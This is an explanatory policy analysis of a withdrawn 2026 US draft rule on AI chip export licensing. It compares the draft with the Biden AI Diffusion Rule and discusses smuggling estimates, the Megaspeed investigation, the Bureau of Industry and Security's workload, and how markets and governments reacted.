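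The control applied to closed models, whose weights the developer does not publish, if they were trained with 10^26 or more operations. Applications to export such weights outside the allied group faced a presumption of denial. Companies from the allied group could still store such weights in most other countries if they met security requirements. An American developer could therefore have stored its newest model on its own secure servers in Singapore, but it probably could not have got permission to give the weights to a Singaporean company. Customers in Singapore could still have used the model over the internet.

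BIS did not control published model weights because it judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks at the time. It also exempted closed models no more capable than the best published model, since nobody would need to steal them. The threshold for control would therefore have risen as open models improved.

The control extended to weights that foreign companies produced with American chips or with chips made using American technology. Cloud companies in the United States were also warned about customers that were American subsidiaries of companies from outside the allied group. If such a customer wanted to train a model above the threshold, the cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model.

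Reuters found nothing about model weights in the document it saw, while Bloomberg reported that individual licences would deal with them. The reports could both be right if the draft contained no general control on weights but let BIS approve a sale of, say, 60,000 chips on condition that the buyer protected any model it trained or stored on them. Such a condition would have bound only the buyers of licensed chips, not an American developer that wanted to send its weights to a data centre built years earlier.

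### The two rules side by side

The entries for the March draft in this table come from press reports and leave out embargoed countries, whose treatment neither rule changed.

| | AI Diffusion Rule | March draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence | Buyers worldwide, unless an exception applies | Nearly all buyers worldwide, with possible exemptions for small purchases |
| What decides the review | Country first, then quantity and security | Mainly quantity |
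| Caps | Per country, and per company for vetted operators | None reported |
| Allies | 18 exempt if the buyer signs a certificate | No general exemption |
| Small orders | No licence up to 26.9 million TPP a year | Simple review up to 1,000 GB300s, or an exemption with monitoring and anti-linking software |
| Investment in the United States | Not required | Expected for the largest purchases, perhaps with security guarantees as an alternative |
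| Model weights | Licence for the most advanced closed models | No general control reported; possibly conditions in individual licences |
| American cloud companies | Could build in most countries under one authorisation, within percentage limits | No special route reported |

The Biden rule set its thresholds in TPP, while the draft reportedly set them in numbers of chips. The next table converts between the two units at 15,832 TPP for an H100 and 60,000 for a GB300-generation GPU. It assumes Reuters' figure of 100,000 chips refers to GB300s, as Bloomberg's figures do.

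| Threshold | Rule | TPP | H100s | GB300-generation GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | AI Diffusion Rule | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 450 |
| Top of the lowest tier | March draft | 60 million | 3,800 | 1,000 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | AI Diffusion Rule | 790 million | 50,000 | 13,200 |
| Country cap with assurances | AI Diffusion Rule | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 26,300 |
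| Highest limit for a national validated end user | AI Diffusion Rule | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 84,400 |
| Purchases that need government assurances (Reuters) | March draft | up to 6 billion | up to 379,000 | up to 100,000 |
| Start of the top tier | March draft | 12 billion | 758,000 | 200,000 |

The draft's lowest tier was more than twice as large as the Biden rule's small-order limit of 1,700 H100s. It was still larger when measured by 8-bit speed, at which 1,000 GB300-generation GPUs equal about 2,500 H100s. But if the draft had counted every chip equally, the lowest tier would have covered only 1,000 H100s, fewer than the Biden rule allowed.

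The Biden rule's limit reset each calendar year, so the institute that wanted 800 GB300-generation GPUs could have bought 400 in December and 400 in January without a licence. The Biden rule also set lighter conditions. A Polish university that wanted 16 H100s would have signed a certificate, while the draft would have required it to go through a licence review or accept monitoring and special software.

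For large buyers, the difference between the two rules depends heavily on the country. Under the Biden rule, the cloud company that wanted 60,000 GB300-generation GPUs (3.6 billion TPP) would have needed a certificate if it was German and building in Germany. If it was Polish and building in Poland, its order would have been more than four times the national cap. It could have applied to become a national validated end user, but even then it would have had to wait until the last quarter of 2026 to install all of its chips. Under the draft, the company would have needed preclearance and a licence in either case, and perhaps promises from its government.

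If the state-backed company that wanted 250,000 chips was in Saudi Arabia, it would have gained most from the change. Its order came to 15 billion TPP, three times the highest limit the Biden rule set for any national validated end user. BIS had not set limits for the years after 2027, so the company could not have counted on a higher limit later. The draft would have given it a way to get the chips, but only with its government's involvement and probably a large American investment.

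The Trump administration had already exceeded the Biden limits in its Gulf deals. In November 2025 it approved 35,000 GB300s each for Humain and G42. Each company's allocation came to 2.1 billion TPP, while the Biden rule would have allowed a national validated end user 1.58 billion in that quarter.

### Was the draft "diffusion 2.0"?

An industry source told Axios that the draft was essentially "diffusion 2.0". Commerce said on 5 March that it would not return to the "burdensome" Biden rule. Neither was neutral, because the chip industry had fought the Biden rule and wanted lighter controls, and Commerce had publicly promised to replace that rule with something much simpler.

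The source had a good case about how the rules worked. Both required licences worldwide, with easier terms for small orders, and both vetted large data centre operators in advance. The Biden rule's limits for national validated end users applied per company and per country, as the draft's top threshold reportedly did. The Biden rule also included the government-to-government assurances that Reuters reported in the draft, under the same name, but used them only to raise a country's cap. A Polish company could have bought chips within the normal cap without a promise from its government. The two rules also shared a number in the government's register, RIN 0694-AJ90, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's record of the Biden rule shows.

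Commerce could cite the draft's lack of country groups and caps as a difference from the Biden rule. One of its main complaints about that rule had been that it gave dozens of countries second-tier status. The draft would have removed that distinction, at least on paper, since Poland and Germany would have faced the same tiers. But it would have done so largely by taking away Germany's exemption. Alper and Nellis call this a marked departure from Biden's approach, which assumed that close allies should be exempt from most restrictions.

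Commerce's position on the complaint about burden is weak. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the Biden rule to produce only 800 additional submissions from companies, even though the requirement was worldwide, because the exceptions covered so many sales. Nobody has published an estimate for the draft, but it had no exemption for allies, so the number would almost certainly have been higher. There is also little sign that the draft's text was simpler. Its 129 pages may have held about as much text as the Biden rule's 41, which the Federal Register set in three columns of small type.

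Tom's Hardware's *US govt preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware* calls the draft "considerably stricter" than the Biden rule. That is right for France and Japan, and for any buyer that would have had to invest in the United States, since the Biden rule never required such investment. It is doubtful for Saudi Arabia and India, where the Biden rule limited how much a company could buy however good its security was. The Biden rule also favoured construction in the United States, but it did so by requiring American cloud companies to keep half of their computing power there, while the draft would have had foreigners pay for more of the construction.

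The draft had no reported caps, but Reuters' description of the administration gaining leverage "as it decides how many AI chips to give to each country" suggests that officials could still have rationed chips through individual decisions. Under the Biden rule, a company in India could see the limit in advance and count on a presumption of approval up to that limit, and BIS planned to publish how much of each country's allocation was left. None of the reports gives the standard that officials would have used to review applications under the draft.

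That standard would have mattered more to most allied buyers than the licence requirement. If BIS had presumed approval for German companies and answered within two weeks, the draft would have meant some paperwork for them. If it had reviewed each case without a deadline, a German cloud company could have waited for months, as G42 did, while a data centre it had already paid for stood empty. The draft might also have brought back allied status for the largest purchases. According to TrendForce's summary of Bloomberg's report, only "allies" could have bought more than 200,000 GB300s for one company in one country. The Biden rule named its 18 allies in the Federal Register, but no report on the draft explains which countries would have counted as allies.

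## Would worldwide licensing have kept chips from being diverted to China?

Worldwide licensing would probably have made large smuggling schemes harder to run, because officials would have had to approve each big order before the chips left. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would also have had to handle applications from France and Japan when it was short of staff and slow to act on buyers it already suspected.

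The security argument begins with the profit from smuggling. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, reports that smuggled servers can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. A broker who buys $10 million of servers in a country without controls and gets them to China can therefore make $5 million to $10 million before expenses.

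Brokers with such margins can afford to change routes. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. If BIS requires licences for Malaysia, a broker can register a new company in Brazil. A worldwide requirement would remove that option.

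Officials would also have learned from licence applications who was buying the chips, who owned the buyer and where the chips were going. They could have refused a doubtful order, or approved it on condition that the buyer did not resell the chips or rent them to Chinese companies. A buyer that broke the condition would have violated American export rules, whatever the law in its own country.

The shipments through Vietnam suggest a weakness in this reasoning, because exporters have needed a licence for Vietnam since late 2023. Some of the shipments may be older than that, but a smuggler willing to lie to customs may also ignore a licence requirement.

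### How many chips reach China

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total AI computing power, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The study compares chips by their 8-bit speed, and on that measure the central estimate equals about 260,000 GB300-generation GPUs. A single company owning that many in one country would have fallen into the March draft's top tier.

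Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which describe diverted or missing chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI discounts this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It then scales the result up, assuming that authorities and journalists detect only about a quarter of all diversion. Research on tax evasion and corporate fraud influenced this assumed rate.

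The second method multiplies the number of vendors inside China, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had developed this approach for an earlier estimate. It found 132 listings for controlled chips in three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

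Epoch AI compares its results with those of CNAS and of the analyst Aqib Zakaria:

| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Zakaria | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diversion cases | Through 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from sales in China | Through 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
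| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

These figures are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Zakaria started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS. The share of diversion that investigators catch is also largely a guess, and assuming 80 per cent rather than 10 per cent cuts the estimated total to an eighth.

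According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but two countries' records of the same trade often disagree. For example, the importer may record where the goods were made, while the exporter records where they are shipped next.

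### What prosecutors have alleged

Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of reported diversions. In the larger, US prosecutors charged several employees of the American server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. The indictment traces $510 million of servers to China in April and May 2025. It also alleges that most of the servers the front company ordered for the defendants went to China, and that the front company could not have stored or used so many.

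No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are true, a preclearance visit of the kind reportedly included in the March draft might have exposed the scheme, since an inspector would have found no data centre big enough for the order. But the defendants worked for the seller, and licence officials rely heavily on what sellers tell them.

Smaller cases have gone further. A plea deal involving the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offences including fraud in the purchase of servers. Those cases concern false statements under Singaporean law, because Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

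### The Megaspeed case

The second large case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia reportedly counted servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or some may have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not count. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

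Officials have confirmed much less than this. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs stated in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. Police were still investigating whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. They had asked for American help getting information from Supermicro, but received little.

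The police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed offences over the declarations. They did warn her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continued.

The US Commerce and Justice departments gave their account of the investigation on 16 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Commerce had noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list. American agents also did an on-site check with Singaporean officers that month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

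On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. In the rule, BIS cites a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion but does not say that any diversion occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. News organisations have reported American suspicions that Huang passed information to Beijing. China rejects these suspicions, and even if true they would not show where the chips went.

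The draft rule would have let BIS hold up a large order from Megaspeed until it knew who owned the company. Without it, exporters in practice needed a licence to supply Megaspeed only if its parent company was in China or another restricted country, and C4ADS describes Megaspeed's ownership as opaque. If no licence was required, a sale could go ahead unless BIS found grounds to stop it.

But the government may not act even when it knows about a suspicious company. BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after the on-site check. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been late, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Former Commerce officials alleged broader failures to act on evidence of smuggling in CBS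 News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*.

Officials held back from listing other companies besides Megaspeed. BIS had added no names to the Entity List since October 2025, and the government had put off listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist amid Nvidia investigation*, a syndicated Reuters report. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with China might also have hesitated to refuse licences. But it could have held up exports by leaving applications unanswered, which would have attracted less attention than a public listing.

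### Renting chips abroad

Instead of smuggling chips, a Chinese developer can rent them from a foreign data centre and send its work over the internet. ABC News reports that Megaspeed sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Before the November rule, such rental was generally legal if the customer was not under sanctions and did not use the chips for a prohibited purpose. Epoch AI therefore leaves rentals out of its smuggling estimate, so Chinese developers can use more American computing power than that estimate suggests.

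A customer in Shenzhen can log in to a server in Malaysia without any chip moving, so a hardware licence can restrict that customer's access only through conditions on the original sale. For example, officials might approve a data centre operator's order if the operator promises to report its customers and not to rent to companies with a Chinese parent.

The January rule on sales to China requires a list of remote users. The 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain may include limits on rentals, but their requirements are unpublished.

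Such conditions would not have covered chips that were already abroad when the draft took effect, and a Chinese customer could have hidden behind a subsidiary or a reseller. To enforce them, data centres would have had to find out who controlled each account, much as banks check their customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs a "Know Your Customer" scheme or something similar to enforce its existing policies. The November rule instead controlled remote access directly.

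Restricting chip rentals could also make smuggling more profitable, because a developer that can no longer rent chips in Malaysia may pay more for smuggled ones. Rental restrictions therefore work best alongside better enforcement against smuggling.

### Could BIS have handled the applications?

BIS had about 500 staff and had lost a series of long-serving officials by January 2026, according to *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026). A letter to the bureau published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) says that the average licence application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, and that BIS processed 20 per cent fewer applications. The bureau had handled nearly 38,000 in fiscal 2023 (*AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, Transport Topics), so the 2025 total was probably around 30,000.

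Applications to export to close allies moved no faster. Chip export licences for countries such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry data cited by Transport Topics. The regulations require BIS to decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, but the Senate letter cites reports that BIS was holding some indefinitely. In a survey by the US-China Business Council (2026), a trade group, only 30 per cent of companies said BIS largely or moderately followed its own procedures and timelines.

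Nobody has published an estimate of how many applications the draft would have created. Each extra 1,000 would have added about 3 per cent to the number BIS processed in 2025. By that measure, an extra 800, the number of submissions expected under the AI Diffusion Rule, would have been manageable, while 10,000 would have increased the total by a third. But a preclearance that involves a site visit and talks with a foreign government takes far more work than a routine application. The workload would also have depended on how many small buyers accepted monitoring and anti-linking software to avoid a licence.

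For an honest buyer, the cost of waiting depends on when it applies. Take the cloud company that wants 60,000 GB300-generation GPUs, and suppose that its site costs $4.3 billion without the chips, in line with the earlier estimate for a larger project. If the finished site stands empty for 76 days and capital costs 10 per cent a year, the delay costs:

$4.3 billion × 10% × 76/365 ≈ $90 million

That is about 5 per cent of the chips' price. A company that applied before it started building might lose almost nothing if it could rely on getting an answer in time.

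A worldwide licence requirement could also have weakened security. Without more staff, BIS could have had less time to investigate the riskiest buyers, such as a new trading company in Kuala Lumpur, because its officials would also have been reviewing orders from buyers such as a Danish hospital.

### Would buyers have turned to Huawei?

A company tired of waiting for an American licence could in principle have bought Chinese chips instead, but few were available. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites estimates that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, compared with about 6.89 million for the United States. The B300 belongs to the same GPU generation as the GB300. At the low end, the cloud company's order would have taken nearly all of Huawei's output for the year. Even at the high end, Huawei could not have filled an order in the draft's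 top tier. Chinese developers also wanted its chips.

Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, according to the Hudson Institute, and Huawei's recent Ascend 950PR still lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. A foreign company that wanted to train a frontier model had little reason to switch to Huawei because of a delay of a few months.

The risk was greater for buyers that needed only modest computing power, such as a government that wanted to run existing models on its own servers. A buyer that has adapted its software to Huawei's chips may stay with them, so a few early losses could matter more to American suppliers as Huawei's production grows.

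### Could a narrower rule have done the same?

Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, the think tank that estimated Huawei's production, told Alper and Nellis that the draft could help the government deal with diversion to China and make the construction of the most powerful AI supercomputers more secure. But he considered its worldwide licence requirements "overly broad", which made him concerned about leverage over allies.

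The known cases support the first part of his assessment, since most of the reported diversion involved very large orders that officials could have examined in advance. But the cases don't show why a German company buying chips for a German data centre should have needed a licence.

A reporting requirement could have provided much of the same information. Nvidia and the server makers know who places large orders, but Commerce had to ask Nvidia for its Megaspeed records months into its investigation. If exporters had to report every sale of more than 1,000 GPUs, BIS would receive such records automatically. The AI Diffusion Rule had a similar notification requirement for small orders.

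BIS could then have required licences only for places and buyers that looked risky. The November rule partly follows this approach. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of their "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but exempts sales to American-headquartered companies if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The Commerce Secretary can add countries. Bureaucracy Times objects that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for its choices, and smugglers could still move their business before BIS updates the list.

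Worldwide reporting would make such moves easier to spot. If a newly registered company in Poland ordered 5,000 GPUs, BIS would see the order even though Poland was not on its list. A report filed after the sale might come too late to stop the chips, so BIS could require a few weeks' notice of large shipments and let them proceed unless it objected. Officials would not have the draft's power to attach rental conditions to every large sale. However, a separate control on remote access could cover a data centre in Norway without requiring a licence for each chip it buys.

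## How did investors, companies and governments react?

Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 1.9 per cent and AMD's by as much as 2.3 per cent on 5 March after Bloomberg reported the draft, according to Capacity's *Washington* (2026). Fudan University, citing the Financial Times, gives falls of 1.7 and 2 per cent, probably because the newspaper took its prices at a different time. Nvidia then recovered fully to close at $183.34, up 0.16 per cent, while AMD recovered partly to close at $199.45, down 1.3 per cent, according to Gairola's *Trump Admin Weighs New Export Rules* (2026).

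Nvidia's shares briefly fell 1.9 per cent after the news, cutting its market value of roughly $4.4 trillion by about $84 billion. That is slightly more than the $78 billion of revenue Nvidia was forecasting for the quarter. By the close, its market value was $7 billion higher than the day before. These estimates assume that Nvidia had about as many shares in March as the 24.2 billion its *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists for mid-May.

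The wider market did worse than Nvidia that day. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.6 per cent and the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 0.3 per cent. The Dow Jones index dropped 1,160 points at its lowest and recovered about a third of that. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday, 3/5/2026* (2026) attributes the falls to a jump in oil prices caused by the war with Iran, so part of Nvidia's dip may have been unrelated to chips.

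Nvidia fell more sharply a day later, by 3 per cent. Analysts attributed much of this to Bloomberg's report, according to International Business Times Australia (2026), which also mentions the conflict in the Middle East and news that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China. But investors had time to react to Bloomberg's story on 5 March, and Nvidia ended that day higher. They may have needed longer to take in Reuters' account, which described a demand for investment in American data centres, but nobody can separate that effect from the others.

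| Date | Nvidia's closing price | Change on the day | Change in market value | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | $183.34 | +0.16% | +$7 billion | Oil prices jump, US shares fall |
| 6 March | $177.82 | −3.01% | −$134 billion | Middle East conflict, end of H200 production for China |
| 16 March | $183.22 | +1.65% | +$72 billion | US shares recover, Nvidia's conference opens |

### After the withdrawal

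News of the withdrawal came too late to affect trading on Friday 13 March. Freifeld's report for Reuters is timestamped 4:43 p.m., and New York's exchanges close at 4 p.m. Nvidia closed at $180.25 that day, according to International Business Times Australia (2026).

Nvidia's shares closed 1.65 per cent higher on Monday 16 March, the day its chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke at GTC, the company's annual conference. The shares were already up about 2 per cent before he spoke (Roshan, 2026, *Why Nvidia stock is up around 2% ahead of GTC*), and they closed lower than they had stood when the speech began (Sherwood News, 2026). J2T's *Stock Market Today, March 16* (2026) credits the speech for the day's gain, but the timing doesn't fit that explanation.

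The withdrawal may have contributed to Nvidia's early gain, but the Nasdaq was already up 1.1 per cent when Roshan wrote. Nvidia's gain exceeded the Nasdaq's by about 0.9 percentage points, worth some $39 billion, which could reflect a combination of the withdrawal, hopes for the conference and ordinary fluctuation. Nvidia then closed 12 cents below its 5 March closing price.

### What a one-day price move can show

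When investors hear about a rule that the government might never adopt, the share price should fall by less than the rule would cost. In the simplest case, where nobody expected the rule beforehand:

fall in market value = chance of adoption × loss if adopted

The $84 billion dip in Nvidia's value does not show how much harm investors expected the rule to do, because it also depended on how likely they thought the rule was to take effect. Bloomberg's story had warned that Commerce might shelve the proposal. If the whole dip was a response to the draft, investors might have seen a 10 per cent chance of a rule that would cost Nvidia $840 billion (19 per cent of its value), or equally a 50 per cent chance of one that would cost it $168 billion (3.8 per cent).

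Investors also knew that some replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule was coming, because BIS had promised one in May 2025. If the share price already allowed for a mild rule, the dip reflected only how much worse the draft looked. Even that is uncertain, because share prices ordinarily fluctuate. On 6 March, Nvidia's highest and lowest prices differed by 3.2 per cent of the previous close.

Share prices are an even weaker measure of the harm to buyers. If Nvidia could have sold the same chips to American customers, a licence delay might have left a Polish data centre empty for months without hurting Nvidia's shareholders. A leaked draft can even bring sales forward, since foreign buyers have a reason to order before the rule takes effect. The price moves are therefore poor evidence that the draft was harmless, though they make it unlikely that investors thought the rule both likely to take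 effect and ruinous for Nvidia.

### Companies and trade bodies

The chip makers said almost nothing in public. Gairola reports that Nvidia declined to comment to the financial news service Benzinga and that AMD did not immediately respond. Neither company immediately responded to Axios (2026). The industry's best-known assessment, "diffusion 2.0", came from an unnamed source in Axios.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, also appears to have made no public statement on the draft. It had been quick to attack the Biden rule, calling its licensing requirements "onerous" in the *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), released on 13 January 2025 in response to the decision to publish the rule. Its president, John Neuffer, said the association was "deeply disappointed". The draft would have required licences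 of more allied buyers than the Biden rule did, so the association very likely had objections to it.

Chip makers had practical reasons to keep quiet, however. Unlike the Biden rule, which had been published, the March draft was known only through press reports and could still change. Commerce withdrew it eight days after the first report. Chip makers also depend on BIS for their licences, and a company that hopes to change a draft may get further by talking to officials than by criticising them publicly.

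The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements because it considered them untested and thought rushing them could damage trust in American chips abroad, according to DQIndia's *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act*. That position would also have applied to the draft rule's anti-linking software, which would have gone further than tracking.

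Capacity pointed out in a commentary article that, under the draft rule, Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have needed licences for their foreign data centres, as would their foreign competitors. All of them already waited months for chips, and a government review of unknown length would have made construction harder to plan. That risk would have been more serious for a small operator with one half-built data centre than for a large company that could spread it over dozens of sites. Operators whose chips were already running might have gained, because customers would have had fewer alternatives.

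Fudan University's commentary describes another problem for companies that rent out computing power. They would probably get no chips if they refused to tell American officials about their customers, but they could lose those customers' trust if they agreed. This concern is reasonable for a bank or ministry that rents servers because it wants confidentiality. It is less convincing for ordinary business customers, many of whom already use American cloud companies that American courts can order to hand over records.

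### Members of Congress

No member of Congress appears to have commented publicly on the draft. Lawmakers had written to the administration about the rule it was meant to replace, and their letters give some idea of how they might have divided over the draft.

In a 2025 letter, Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, agreed with critics that the Biden rule was too complicated and burdensome. But they wanted its replacement to keep the "center of gravity for AI infrastructure in the United States" and set strong security requirements for data centres abroad. The draft's investment condition and site visits fit that request quite well, but the draft was reportedly burdensome too, so the letter doesn't show that either senator would have supported it.

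A House letter from the same year, published by the office of Representative McCormick, a Georgia Republican, put more weight on sales. It objected that the Biden rule was especially hard on more than 150 second-tier countries, including some NATO allies, and warned that they would turn to America's competitors. The draft reportedly had no country caps, which would have addressed part of this complaint. But the warning about lost customers would also have applied to the draft, for Germany and Japan as much as for Poland.

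On 20 March, a week after the withdrawal, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for stronger controls. They wrote after prosecutors had charged the Supermicro employees. According to *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026), they wanted Commerce to begin carrying out some of the measures against diversion in their Chip Security Act without waiting for Congress to pass it. This would have added checks on where chips go without requiring a licence for every buyer.

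Democrats mainly criticised the gap that the Biden rule had left. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded documents from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about loopholes that she blamed on the bureau's attempt to rescind the rule. One concerned the checks that contract chip factories must make on their customers. In her letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren cites reporting that this loophole might be letting high-end chips reach Beijing. Her letter and the Republicans' letter both came after the withdrawal and were mainly about chips reaching China.

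### China and India

The Chinese government also seems to have made no official statement about the draft. Journalists at the foreign ministry's briefing on 6 March asked about economic growth, Iran, shipping and an election in Nepal, but nobody raised AI chips (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on March 6, 2026*, 2026).

Beijing reacted very differently to the November rule. The day after Commerce issued it, a foreign ministry spokesperson called it "typical economic coercion", according to *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the ministry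 also complained of interference in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries.

The most likely reason for the difference is that the November rule was law and openly targeted Chinese access to chips abroad. The March draft was unpublished and would have changed little about direct sales to China, which already needed licences. Its immediate burden would have fallen on other countries, and China had little to gain from protesting on their behalf. Fudan University's commentary, published on 24 March, is much more hostile and argues that foreign data centres would have become something like an American "enclave". But academics wrote it, and it is not a statement of Chinese policy.

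No official Indian response to the draft is known either, although India had good reason to follow it. The country was still uneasy about its second-tier place in the Biden rule, according to Business Today (2026). In February 2026 its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had announced 20,000 more GPUs for a national programme that already had 38,000 (Digital India, *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000*, 2026). If the new ones were H100s, their combined TPP would equal that of about 5,300 GB300-generation GPUs. Under the draft as Bloomberg described it, a single company buying them all would have needed preclearance, whereas at the time it could buy them without a licence.

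### Does dependence on Washington strengthen the case for domestic computing?

Governments in Europe, the Gulf and South-East Asia have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to their own AI programmes, much of it on the assumption that they can buy Nvidia's chips. Capacity, which quotes no foreign official, points out that several of these programmes are meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology, yet under the draft they would have needed American approval to start.

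Indian commentators had drawn a similar conclusion earlier. Takshashila Institution's *The AI Diffusion Framework Was Repealed. What Does This Mean For India?* (2025) suggests that Vaishnaw's talk of Indian-designed GPUs by 2029 could be a response to American attempts to control the technology. Just Security's *U.S. Export Control Unpredictability*, which does not discuss the March draft, reports that Indian defence technology firms are hedging more cheaply, by writing software that can run on older or domestically made chips, so that a refused licence would not stop their work. It warns that this could make Indian and American military systems harder to connect.

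How much a country gains from domestic capacity depends on what kind it builds. A French-owned data centre in France keeps data under French law and out of an American company's control. But if it uses Nvidia chips, its next expansion would still have needed US permission under the draft. Designing chips at home helps more, though perhaps less than it seems, because an Indian GPU made in Taiwan with American technology could still fall under US export rules.

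Software that runs on several kinds of chip is therefore the more convincing response for a country that wants to keep its hospitals and ministries running. It does little to help a country that wants to train a frontier model, because no other supplier could offer comparable chips in large numbers.

This dependence existed before the draft, as President Trump's earlier threat over digital taxes shows, and continued after the draft was withdrawn. The Just Security article blames unpredictable, case-by-case decisions more than licensing itself, and calls for faster and more transparent rules. If so, a published system with clear criteria and deadlines might have worried Indian companies less than the unwritten policy they faced after the withdrawal.

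## Why did Commerce withdraw the draft?

No official has publicly explained why Commerce withdrew the March draft. The best-supported explanation is that people in the White House disagreed with the draft's approach, since one of them told a reporter so about a week before the withdrawal. The evidence for industry pressure, trade talks and other causes is circumstantial, though more than one of them could have played a part.

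### What the government disclosed

OIRA concluded its 15-day review on 13 March 2026 and marked the rule "Withdrawn", according to BTW Media, a technology news site that examined the office's record. The office gave no reason and left the publication date blank. Other agencies' comments had been due on 12 March, according to the source who described the process to Axios.

An unnamed US official told Reuters that "this supposed rule was always a draft and remains a draft" and that the discussions reported in the press had been preliminary (Freifeld 2026). Commerce did not immediately respond to Reuters. The official's statement explains little about the withdrawal, because every rule under OIRA review is a draft. However, the word "remains" suggests that BIS had not necessarily dropped the project.

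"Withdrawn" formally means the agency took its draft back, but an agency may do this because the White House asked it to. Under the 1993 executive order on regulatory review, OIRA has to explain in writing why it returns a draft to an agency, but a withdrawal doesn't require that explanation. The record therefore doesn't show whether Lutnick, Kessler or someone in the White House made the decision.

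### What withdrawal means in law

The withdrawal changed no export control. A company that needed a licence to ship AI chips to Vietnam on 12 March still needed one on 14 March, and shipments to France still needed none in practice. BIS could still send OIRA a revised draft, or the same one, for a new review. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a blog post from the day after the withdrawal, had no explanation for it but predicted a revised version "sooner rather than later". BIS took eight months to issue the November rule.

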